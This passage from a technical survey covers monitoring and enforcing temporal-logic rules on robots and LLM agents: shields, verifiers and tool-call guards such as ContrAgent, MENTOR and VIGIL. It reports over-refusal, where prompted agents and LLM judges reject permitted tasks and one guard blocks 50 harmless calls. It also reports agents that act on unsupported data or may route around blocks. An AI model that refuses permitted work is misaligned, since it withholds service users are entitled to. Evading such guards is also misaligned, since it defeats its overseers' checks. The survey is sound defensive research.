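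The language-model studies have barely tested these limits. Agentproof's workflows have 5 to 12 steps, and CaMeLoT's security plan has eight. Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, but that graph contained no data. Tracking ten yes-or-no facts about the data could turn those 5,000 steps into about five million states.

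## Monitoring the constraints during the run

A plan that has passed every check can still break a rule if the run differs from the model. Suppose the rover follows its rule-keeping plan over loose ground, and each of its three drives uses 20 units of battery instead of 15. A monitor should detect the extra battery use in time for the rover to react.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

"True" and "false" are not enough for a monitor, because later events can change the answer. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts:

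| Verdict | If the run stopped now | If the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently true | The trace satisfies the formula | Every continuation satisfies it |
| Permanently false | The trace violates the formula | Every continuation violates it |
| Currently true | The trace satisfies the formula | Some continuation violates it |
| Currently false | The trace violates the formula | Some continuation satisfies it |

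Each formula has exactly one verdict at each step. A permanent verdict never changes, so the monitor can stop checking that formula. A current verdict becomes final when the run ends.

The run with three slow drives gives these verdicts on the sending rule and the battery rule:

| Position | Action | Battery | G (sample → F send) | G enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 | currently true | currently true |
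| 1 | drive | 80 | currently true | currently true |
| 2 | drive | 60 | currently true | currently true |
| 3 | extend | 60 | currently true | currently true |
| 4 | sample | 50 | currently false | currently true |
| 5 | stow | 50 | currently false | currently true |
| 6 | drive | 30 | currently false | currently true |
| 7 | send | 20 | currently true | permanently false |

The monitor reports the battery violation only at the transmission, too late to prevent it. Once the rover took the sample at position 4, it could no longer keep all four rules. It had 50 units left, and even a normal drive and a transmission would have reduced that to 25. A useful warning has to come before the rover takes the sample, while it can still keep its rules by not taking one.

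Monitoring several rules together can give an earlier warning. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who pays for a booking must eventually get a ticket, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels. The ticket rule is currently false and the cancellation rule is currently true, so separate monitors report no violation. A monitor for both rules together immediately reports "permanently false", because the customer must get a ticket but may no longer do so after cancelling. Combining the rover's formulas would not give this earlier warning, because they don't include how much charge a drive uses, which the monitor would need to get from the mission model.

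### Computing the verdicts

One way to compute the verdicts is to step an automaton through the trace. The sending rule needs two states, one for "nothing unsent" and one for "carrying an unsent sample". Before the run, a program labels each state with a verdict by checking which states the run could still reach from it:

- An accepting state is permanently true if the run can reach only accepting states from it, and currently true otherwise.
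- Any other state is permanently false if the run can reach no accepting state from it, and currently false otherwise.

During the run, the monitor follows one transition per event and reads the new state's label. The automaton has to be deterministic, or one trace could lead to several states with different labels. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that one labelled automaton can replace four separate ones. However, their written procedure contains a slip, because it labels a state "currently false" only if the run both can and cannot reach an accepting state, which is impossible.

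The alternative is formula progression, in which the monitor rewrites the formula after each event, as some planners do during their search. For example, G F[0,1000] p means that p must never stay false for more than 1,000 milliseconds. Suppose a reading arrives every 100 milliseconds. After one false reading, the formula becomes F[0,900] p ∧ G F[0,1000] p. After another, the 900 becomes 800. When p is true again, the formula returns to its original form. If p is false for eleven readings in a row, the formula becomes "false" and the monitor reports a violation.

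Progression avoids building a large automaton, but it can miss a contradiction. If the rover took a sample under a radio-silence rule, the remaining formula would contain F send ∧ G ¬send. No continuation satisfies this, yet simple rewriting leaves it unchanged. The monitor would have to run a satisfiability check to detect the contradiction.

The monitoring algorithm can also contain mistakes. Kosaian and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that a progression algorithm for MLTL is correct, and they found and fixed several errors in the original pen-and-paper proofs. Isabelle can export their version as runnable code.

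### Rules that a monitor cannot decide

A monitor can reach a permanent verdict during the run for some forms of rule but not for others:

| Rule | Can become permanently true | Can become permanently false |
|---|---|---|
| G enough | no | yes |
| F sample | yes | no |
| G (sample → F send) | no | no |
| G F report | no | no |
| F G docked | no | no |
| G[0,60] (sample → F[0,10] send) | yes | yes |

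*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves this for "every request is eventually acknowledged", which has the same form as the sending rule. Any unfinished run can continue with an acknowledgement for every request, or with a request that nobody ever acknowledges. The paper concludes that no monitor with the verdicts "true", "false" and "unknown" is useful for this property. The four verdicts are more informative here because "currently false" shows that the rover is carrying an unsent sample, but they still can't show whether the rover will ever send it.

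Researchers disagree about which properties to call monitorable. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) calls the beginning of a run "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a permanent verdict, and a property non-monitorable if it has even one ugly beginning. This strict definition excludes some rules worth monitoring. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses the formula p ∧ G F p. If p is false at the start, the monitor can report a violation immediately, but if p is true, nothing that happens later can settle the formula. The paper therefore also considers weak monitorability, which requires only that some beginning is not ugly.

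Facts about the system can make more rules decidable, because they exclude continuations the system could never produce. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) describes earlier work that extends monitoring in this way. For example, a monitor that uses the rover's battery model can report, once the rover has taken five samples at C, that the sending rule can no longer be satisfied.

### Monitors on aircraft and spacecraft

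R2U2, the Realizable Responsive Unobtrusive Unit, monitors rules written in MLTL, whose time bounds limit how long each verdict can take. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), one version ran on an FPGA (a chip with configurable circuits) already on an unmanned aircraft. It only read sensor values from the aircraft's data bus, so its developers didn't have to add hardware or change the flight software.

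Kosaian and colleagues report that the team behind Gateway's Vehicle System Manager uses R2U2 for on-board checks and to check timelines on the ground. They also list vehicles whose designers wrote rules in MLTL, including NASA's Swift and DragonEye aircraft, a high-altitude balloon, a sounding rocket and several small satellites. Not all of these necessarily flew with R2U2. On the International Space Station, NASA used MLTL to distinguish between faults in the knee of the humanoid robot Robonaut2.

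A monitor shares the vehicle with the flight software, so engineers must also show that the monitor itself is safe. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and gave advance warning of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The developers proved the monitors' C code correct and used randomised tests to show that it would not crash or exceed its time and memory bounds. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a monitor that runs in hardware on the unmanned aircraft super-ARTIS and has formal guarantees on its resource use.

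The Linköping helicopter's monitor checks individual actions as well as general rules. When the helicopter picks up a box with its electromagnet, Doherty and colleagues have the monitor check the formula F[0,5000] G[0,1000] attached. The box must be attached within five seconds and then stay attached for at least one second, so the monitor can detect when the magnet grips briefly and lets go. Another formula requires the box to stay attached until the helicopter starts to put it down. Without this second formula, the monitor might not detect a dropped box until the end of the flight. The team tested the deliveries only in simulation because the winch was still under development.

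The formula exec U (¬exec ∧ φ), where "exec" is true while an action is running, tests whether the action's effect φ still holds when the action ends. The formula exec U (φ U ¬exec) has been proposed as equivalent, but it is true whenever the action ends, with or without the effect, because "until" requires nothing of φ once ¬exec is true.

Checking the formulas takes little computing power. On the helicopter's onboard processor, progression took 30 to 72 microseconds per formula for each new state. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, calculate that 5 percent of the processor's time is enough to check 125 copies of G F[0,1000] p or 75 of a more complex formula. Their planning missions never needed more than a few dozen formulas at once. Checking a one-hour deadline takes no more computation than checking a one-second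 deadline. Collecting and processing the sensor data is a more likely bottleneck, so designers mark which conditions the helicopter should monitor.

### Monitoring a plan's assumptions

A strategy that satisfies "assumptions → goal" no longer guarantees the goal once an assumption fails. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues) calls it a silent mission failure when the mission fails but the user still believes it succeeded. For example, the paper's planner treats photographing an area as a single step that always works, but a drone that tilts or drifts during the exposure may miss part of the area. The monitor therefore checks that the drone stays near its target, with its roll and pitch below about three degrees, while the camera takes the picture.

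They write their monitors in a stream language, in which each output is a sequence of values computed from input sequences. An output could be the average of the last three altitude readings, or how far the drone has strayed into a no-fly zone. Such a monitor can also predict. In a simulated patrol of three locations, it repeatedly computed the aircraft's future path from its position, its speed and the wind, and sent the controller one of three events:

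| Prediction | Response |
|---|---|
| The aircraft will reach the location but pass far from its centre | Try the location again |
| The aircraft will miss the location completely | Skip it and go to the next |
| The aircraft will drift too far from its planned path | Abort the mission and land |

Gorostiaga and colleagues gradually strengthened the wind during the simulation. On the second flight from location A to location B, the predicted miss rose above 100 metres, and the system calculated new paths until it found one that would reach B. After the second visit to location C, the wind was too strong, and the aircraft was ordered to return to its launch point.

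Before the flight, designers can calculate how much memory such a monitor needs, and this amount doesn't grow with the length of the run. The photography monitor used a constant 13.4 megabytes, but it analysed logs from real flights after they had ended. The team tested the replanning only in simulation.

An assumption monitor would have warned the small rover in time. The proof for its plan assumes that each drive uses at most 16 units. After the first slow drive, the battery holds 80 units instead of 85, so the assumption is permanently false at position 1. At that point, the rover has broken none of its rules and is still three steps from taking the sample.

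Reports should keep failed assumptions separate from broken rules, so that people know what to fix. Xiao and colleagues do this for LLM agents. One of their contracts assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and requires the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. However, when they score a recorded session, a failed assumption takes priority over a broken rule, whichever happened first. If the agent refunds too much and the service fails afterwards, the session doesn't count as a violation. A log should therefore record when each failure happened.

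### Estimating the risk of a violation

A plan can still succeed after an assumption fails. After one slow drive, the rover can still finish with exactly 30 units if its other two drives are normal. A monitor can account for this by estimating the probability that the rest of the plan will keep the rules. If each drive independently has a 10 percent chance of being slow, the plan has a 97.2 percent chance of keeping the battery rule at the start, 81 percent after one slow drive and zero after two. A monitor that warns below 90 percent would do so at position 1, and one that warns below 50 percent would do so at position 2, both before the sample.

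Designers often don't know such probabilities, but software can estimate them from earlier runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that works as follows:

1. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
2. It counts how often each combination of facts followed each other one in recorded runs, and turns the counts into probabilities.
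3. During a new run, it uses these to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state.
4. If the result is below a chosen threshold, it gives a warning.

Wang and colleagues tested it on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms:

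| Warn if the probability of staying safe is below | Average warning time, by scenario | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation, but at the strictest setting it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. The 30 percent setting gave no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came, on average, less than a second before the violation. In one it came 0.01 seconds before, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for a single check. For household agents, Wang and colleagues reduced the time per check from 430 milliseconds to under 50 by calculating the probability for each state in advance.

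The researchers learned each driving model from 30 runs of the scenario, but a statistical guarantee would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs. The tests therefore don't show how accurate the warnings would be on unfamiliar roads. The method also assumes the future depends only on the facts in the current description. If the rover's description leaves out loose ground, the monitor may estimate an 81 percent chance of success after one slow drive, even though the remaining drives are certain to be slow too.

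### Wrong and missing observations

All these verdicts depend on the monitor's readings, which may be wrong, late or missing. False alarms from an overly sensitive monitor can be worse than a missed minor fault. Doherty and colleagues warn that a persistent false alarm could stall the whole system by making it keep treating the mission as failing.

They deal with late data by waiting a set time before evaluating each state, and with noise by relaxing the formulas. For example, a single faulty reading above the limit T violates G (speed ≤ T). They suggest G F[0,τ] (speed ≤ T), which allows high readings as long as at least one reading in every interval of length τ is within the limit. If that is too lenient, the formula can require the speed to stay within the limit for a while after each high reading. Either way, the monitor takes longer to detect real violations. Relaxing a formula is suitable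 only for rules that tolerate brief violations, so it doesn't suit the rover's ban on entering the sand.

When the observations fit more than one possible run, the monitor should report a definite verdict only if it holds for all of them. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define monitorability on this basis for monitors that observe only part of a system. Suppose the rover's battery gauge can be off by up to 3 units. At position 6 it reads 30, so the true charge is between 27 and 33, and the monitor should report the battery rule as "unknown". At position 7 it reads 20, so the charge is at most 23 and the rule is permanently false.

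Later observations can sometimes fill a gap. If the monitor misses the event at position 4, it can't determine whether the rover is carrying an unsent sample. The next transmission resolves this, because the rover sends everything it has collected. This rover also can't recharge, so a later reading of 33 or more shows that the battery never fell below the floor while readings were missing. If the rover had solar panels, its charge could have dropped below 30 and recovered, and the monitor would have to keep reporting "unknown".

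Software agents face the same problem when a tool call times out. A payment may have gone through even though the agent received no confirmation. If the monitor recorded the payment as failed, a rule against paying twice would allow the agent to pay again. The monitor should keep both possibilities open until the agent has checked the account.

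## Stopping or replacing an action that would break a constraint

On an unattended mission, an enforcer must act on the monitor's warnings. It sits between the planner and the agent's motors or software tools. The rules it can guarantee depend on whether it can only stop the agent or can also block and replace individual actions, and on how much it can predict about the future.

### Enforcers that can only halt

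In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed enforcers that observe a system's steps and halt the system when the next step would break a rule. Such an enforcer has no information about later steps, and a halted system cannot repair anything, so the enforcer must reject any unfinished run that already breaks the rule, even if a later step would have corrected it. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that only safety properties meet these conditions.

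The rover's arm, sand and battery rules are safety properties, so a halting enforcer can enforce each one by stopping the rover just before a forbidden action. Several such enforcers can run side by side to enforce all their rules together.

But halting the rover can break the sending rule. Suppose both outward drives are slow and use 20 units each, so the rover reaches C with 60. It takes a sample, stows its arm and drives back to R using the normal amount of charge, which leaves 35 units. Sending the data would leave 25, so the enforcer halts the rover. This satisfies the battery rule, but the sample data never reaches Earth.

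Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a seller has been paid, an enforcer can forbid the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

Halting can't enforce some safety properties, such as "no user waits more than 60 seconds for a file", because time keeps passing after the system stops. If the limit is 60 steps instead, halting works, because a halted system takes no further steps. Similarly, halting can't enforce the rover's deadline if it is "send within two hours". It can enforce "send within ten steps", but only in the sense that a halted rover never takes an eleventh step.

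An enforcer also has to intercept every route to the actions it controls, and the agent must not be able to alter the enforcer. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send one. Some events are outside any enforcer's control. For example, an enforcer can prevent a rover from starting a drive, but it can't stop the wheels from slipping once the rover is moving.

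### Enforcers that can hold back or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a more powerful enforcer, the edit automaton, which can suppress a system's actions and insert others. They required the enforcer to be sound, so that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, so that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

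An edit automaton can meet both by delaying actions. It reports each action to the system as done but keeps it from taking effect, then releases the held actions once the whole sequence satisfies the rule. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this works for any rule that meets three conditions: a program can check the rule on finite runs, a run with no actions satisfies it, and an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. All safety properties meet the third condition, and so do some liveness properties.

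One example is a rule that a system must eventually perform an audit if it does anything. The enforcer can uphold this rule without making the system perform the audit, by holding back every action until the audit happens. If the audit never happens, no action takes effect, and a run with no actions satisfies the rule.

The rover's sending rule also qualifies, because one transmission covers every sample collected so far. An endless run that obeys the rule therefore has infinitely many moments when no sample is waiting to be sent. This would not always be true if each sample needed its own transmission. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a system that must eventually close every file or other resource it opens. If the system always opens another resource before closing the previous one, it can obey the rule forever without everything being closed at once.

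Delaying an action works only if its effects can wait. An enforcer can't hold back an email and also let the system read the reply, and a rover can't continue as if it held a sample it hasn't taken. Delay is more often possible for software agents, because an enforcer can keep their file changes in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and release them at the end.

### Shields

Schneider's result applies to enforcers that lack information about the future, and a mission model can supply some of that information. A shield uses the model to block or replace any action after which the constraints could no longer be guaranteed. It works in five steps:

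1. Before the mission, a program computes the winning region for the rules (the states from which the agent can always keep them).
2. For each state in the region, the program lists the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the region.
3. During the run, the shield tracks the current state of the model and of the automata for the rules.
4. When the planner proposes an action, the shield looks it up. It passes an action that is on the list and blocks or replaces one that is not.
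5. After the action, the shield reads the outcome and updates the state.

In every state of the region, the agent has at least one listed action or can lawfully end the mission. Therefore, if the model is correct, the shield never leaves the agent without a lawful option.

For the rover, when any drive may use 20 units, the lists come down to these conditions:

| Proposed action | The shield allows it if |
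|---|---|
| Drive with nothing unsent | the arm is stowed, the route avoids the sand and the battery holds at least 50 units |
| Take a sample | the battery holds at least 70 units |
| Drive from C to R with an unsent sample | the arm is stowed and the battery holds at least 60 units |
| Send | the battery holds at least 40 units |
| Extend or stow the arm | always |
| End the mission | nothing is unsent |

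After two slow drives, the rover reaches C with 60 units and extends its arm. At position 4 the planner proposes taking a sample, but the shield blocks it because sampling needs 70 units. The block comes three steps before the transmission that would break the battery rule, so the rover can still stow its arm and end the mission without breaking any rule. The halting enforcer acted only when the rover already had to break one rule or the other.

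The shield blocks the sample at 65 units even though a normal return drive would leave enough charge, so the shielded rover completes fewer missions than one following the fixed plan.

A shield built only from rules can also allow useless actions. If the first drive is slow, the rover reaches R with 80 units. Even a normal drive to C would leave 65, so the shield is certain to block the sample, but it still allows the drive because driving breaks no rule. A rover with an unsent sample could also extend and stow its arm forever, since each movement leaves it able to send later. To make the rover send its data, the designer has to add a deadline or have the shield push the agent towards the unfinished duty.

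### Switching to a trusted controller

Computing a winning region can be impractical for a vehicle with complicated physics, so engineers often use two controllers instead. They call this design a Simplex architecture or, in aviation, runtime assurance. A complex planner is normally in control. A supervisor switches to a simple controller when the planner's next action could lead to a state from which that controller could no longer satisfy the constraints. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but not the planner.

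The right switching point depends on what the simple backup controller can do. Suppose the rover's backup can only stow the arm and stop. This keeps all four rules as long as the rover has no unsent data. But the backup can't send data, so the supervisor would have to take over before every sample, and the rover would never complete its mission. If the backup can also drive to R and send, the supervisor can allow a sample at 70 units, the same threshold as the shield.

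After a serious fault, a spacecraft suspends its planned activities and switches to a backup called safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. Waiting is a good backup for a spacecraft drifting between planets, but an aircraft needs a backup that can keep it flying.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have such a backup, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continually predicts the path of an automatic pull-up and takes control from the pilot when further delay would bring that path too close to the ground. In May 2016 it pulled an F-16 out of a dive over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness. The system's designers made it take control late so that it would not interfere with deliberate low flying.

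Designers also need a rule for returning control from the backup to the planner. Without a good one, the planner may resume with the same kind of plan and trigger the backup again, much like the driverless car that kept stopping and starting in an intersection.

### Enforcing rules on tool calls

For an LLM agent, an enforcer can check each tool call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment, a rule could check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, ask the user for confirmation. There are versions for agents that write code, control robots or drive cars. An unattended mission has no user to ask, so the designer has to choose an automatic response.

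Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check each call against the whole run so far. One of their examples is an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and passes the result to the car's planner. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but in a recorded run it validated only the final result. No single call looked wrong. The rule has roughly this form, where x must be the same item in both places:

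G (use(x) → O validated(x))

VIGIL gives the solver Z3 this rule and a list of facts about the run. If the facts contradict the rule, the call breaks it, and the solver's unsatisfiable core identifies the step responsible. VIGIL blocks the call, and the surrounding system can then halt the agent, ask a person, or return the sandbox to an earlier state and have the agent replan. VIGIL checks duties such as "eventually confirm" only at the end of the run, whereas Agent-C checks before each call whether some continuation of the run would still satisfy the constraints.

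In a test on 152 labelled runs, VIGIL flagged 95.8 percent of the runs that broke a policy, and 89.6 percent of its flags were correct. An enforcer with this record would be wrong about one in every ten times it stepped in. VIGIL's verdicts depend on a complete log, because it treats anything missing from the log as something that didn't happen.

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses automata instead of a solver query for each call. It evaluates the proposed call, including running totals such as the number of transfers so far. If the call would break a contract, ContrAgent blocks it and removes it from the monitored trace. It then sends the agent a message naming the contract and, where possible, a next step, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund. When the agent tries to finish, ContrAgent lists any duties still open and prompts the agent to perform them.

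They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents written procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. (SOP-Bench, whose evaluator missed wrong tool inputs, is a different benchmark.) Each domain had 40 tasks. The procedure permits some of them, and success is the share of these that the agent completes. It forbids others, and safety is the share of these that the agent or its guard correctly refuses. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

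| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompted agent and the judging model were safe largely because they refused too much, and this over-refusal got worse as procedures grew. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18 percent of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them.

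ContrAgent's safety also didn't depend on a capable agent. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety stayed at 98 percent, while the prompted agent's safety fell from 94 to 45 percent. But success with ContrAgent fell from 90 to 68 percent, because blocking a weak agent's unsafe actions doesn't make it able to complete the task. Even the stronger model sometimes gave up. In healthcare, success fell from 90 to 83 percent because the agent didn't try again after a block message, although it was allowed to.

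SOPBench's two scores come from different tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent completes a task while obeying every rule. The benchmark also provides its procedures as trees of constraints, which makes them easier to turn into contracts than an ordinary company manual.

### Advising the next lawful step

MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues that turns manuals into formulas, also guides the agent's actions. It converts the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. For each of the agent's positions, a program marks in advance which calls are unsafe and which are progressing. Unsafe calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Progressing calls bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.

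Suppose a manual requires the agent to check the distance before it books a trip, and allows business class only for urgent travel. If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the exact missing distance check. If the agent then tries to book a business-class flight for a trip that isn't urgent, a solver finds permitted values and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. MENTOR still allows calls that follow the rules but make no progress, and reminds the agent what is left to do.

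MENTOR also prevents the agent from ending the task while a duty is open, which addresses the gap left by a shield that only blocks actions. However, it stops doing this after a set number of calls, so it can't guarantee that the agent will fulfil the duty.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as successful only if all five runs succeeded. These are the results for two domains of SOPBench, which they call AgentOrca:

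| Agent | Bank, no shield | Bank, MENTOR | Healthcare, no shield | Healthcare, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 80% | 23% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 80% | 15% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 87% | 92% |

The weakest agents improved the most. On four other sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 3 to 27 percentage points.

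The shield depends heavily on grounding, in which a separate language model, the labeler, converts the user's request and free-text tool results into facts the shield can use. In one set of tasks, the agent Qwen3 8B succeeded in all three runs on 80 percent of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on only 5 percent with Qwen3 as the labeler. Without any shield, the same agent succeeded in all five runs on 33 percent of these tasks, so a shield with poor grounding can be much worse than none.

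### When blocking does not lead to safe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, report a much less encouraging result. They tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk to simulated customers and use a company's software tools. In one version the agent acted directly. In another, a verifier with a copy of the rules checked each action, and the agent could revise a rejected one. On retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the non-compliant calls. Yet hardly any tasks ended both correctly and without a violation:

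| Agent and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier. Blocking didn't improve it, and at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process. Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents found other unsafe routes when the verifier blocked them. But GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2 percent of retail tasks unsafely without a verifier and 20.9 percent with one, so blocking doesn't seem to have changed its behavior.

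Part of the explanation is that a single missed violation makes a whole run unsafe. An audit found that the GPT-OSS-20B agent used data unsupported by the records it had retrieved in 93.7 percent of its retail runs. The verifier was the same small model in another role, not a formal checker, and it had trouble tracing where a value came from. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the model's judgement with a program that compares each value with earlier tool results. MENTOR's rules can already require this comparison, and VIGIL's rules can require two steps to refer to the same item.

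Sah and colleagues report that agents also failed to find a lawful alternative after a block in nearly 85 percent of cases. However, these agents failed most tasks even when nothing went wrong. Runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for runs with a rejection but no tool errors. Much of the apparent failure to recover may therefore be the models' general weakness at these tasks. The models had 9 and 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current agents would respond, and Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has independently replicated the study.

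If poor recovery is the problem, advice on the next step should help. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with guards that mostly just block, using four open models on four sets of tasks. AgentSpec's rules came from the same translation loop as MENTOR's. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the share of single runs that succeeded was:

| Guard | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 36.4% |
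| Progent, rules for single calls that a language model updates | 46.4% |
| AgentSpec | 50.5% |
| MENTOR, with advice as text | 65.1% |

In one task, the user asked for a business-class flight that the manual didn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and 5 runs ended with no flight. In another, DynaGuard misread a rule about customer confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

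This is good evidence that advice helps, although the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because MENTOR also used a language model to interpret free-text tool results, while AgentSpec relied on fixed keywords. It also doesn't show what would happen on the tasks in *The Verifier Tax*, which involve conversations with customers. MENTOR can't check what an agent says to a person, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for such settings.

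Llama 3.1 8B sometimes kept repeating a blocked call despite MENTOR's suggestions. For such models, MENTOR can constrain generation by ruling out tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and boosting tokens that lead to progressing calls. The boost grows each time the agent puts off a progressing call. This raised Llama's success on the adapted retail tasks from 39 to 46 percent of single runs. In both SOPBench domains, however, it lowered the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs, from 76 to 43 percent in banking and from 85 to 59 percent in healthcare.

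## What to do when no plan satisfies every constraint

An enforcer can keep the rover within its rules only while some lawful course of action remains. Suppose both outward drives use 15 units of battery, so the rover reaches C with 70 and the shield allows it to take a sample. The drive back to R then uses 25 units, although the designers assumed that no drive could use more than 20. The rover is now at R with 35 units and an unsent sample, and nobody is in contact. It has two sensible options:

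| Option | Final charge | Battery rule | Sending rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the data | 25 | broken by 5 units | kept |
| Stop without sending | 35 | kept | broken, one sample unsent |

No test of the formulas before the mission would have found this conflict, because the rules are compatible until a drive uses too much charge. The formulas also don't determine which option is better, because each option breaks one of the four rules and so makes their conjunction false. A planner that must satisfy all four returns no plan. Applied literally, the shield's conditions allow the rover only to move its arm, because sending requires 40 units and the rover may end its mission only with nothing unsent.

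A planner can also fail when a plan that satisfies every constraint exists. In their overview of robot planning, Tumova and colleagues point out that the model or its assumptions may be too conservative, or the search method incomplete. Software should rule out these causes before it violates a constraint. This is easy for the rover, because any further drive would leave it with at most 20 units and the sample still unsent. Its constraints do conflict, and people have to decide before the mission how the rover should resolve the conflict.

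### Ranking the rules

The simplest method is to rank the constraints in strict priority order. If a rover cannot send its data without draining the battery below its minimum charge, it sends the data only if sending ranks higher than preserving that minimum. Otherwise, it keeps the data on board.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) generalises this idea for self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and larger for worse violations. The rules are ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The definition does not exclude any outcome as infeasible, because a car must choose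 the least catastrophic option even when every option is bad.

If the rover's designers rank neither rule above the other, the two options are incomparable, and the rulebook leaves the choice open. Censi and colleagues intend this for details that nobody cares about. For an unattended mission, the designers need to rank every pair of rules that could conflict.

One experiment shows how much the ranking of rules matters. Researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of a test car, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the rulebook gave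 higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

A strict order ignores amounts. If the battery floor ranks first, a rover with 39.9 units at R abandons its sample to avoid a breach of 0.1. If sending ranks first, a rover with 12 units sends and is left with 2. The designers can avoid both extremes by splitting the battery rule in two:

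1. Never let the battery fall below 20.
2. Send every sample taken.
3. Never let the battery fall below 30.

Here the rover sends the data, because it will still have 25 units afterward. If it had 28 units at R, it would keep the data, because sending would leave 18. The designers need a reason for the lower threshold, such as the charge the rover needs to survive a night.

### Counting the steps that break a rule

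Another approach is to search for the plan that breaks the rules least. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) measures a violation by the steps that would have to be deleted from the trace for the rest to satisfy the rule. Each deleted step counts according to its duration and the rule's weight. The rules belong to ranked classes, and violations within a class are added together. The planner considers only trajectories that complete the task, and looks for the one with the lowest violation, choosing the fastest if several tie.

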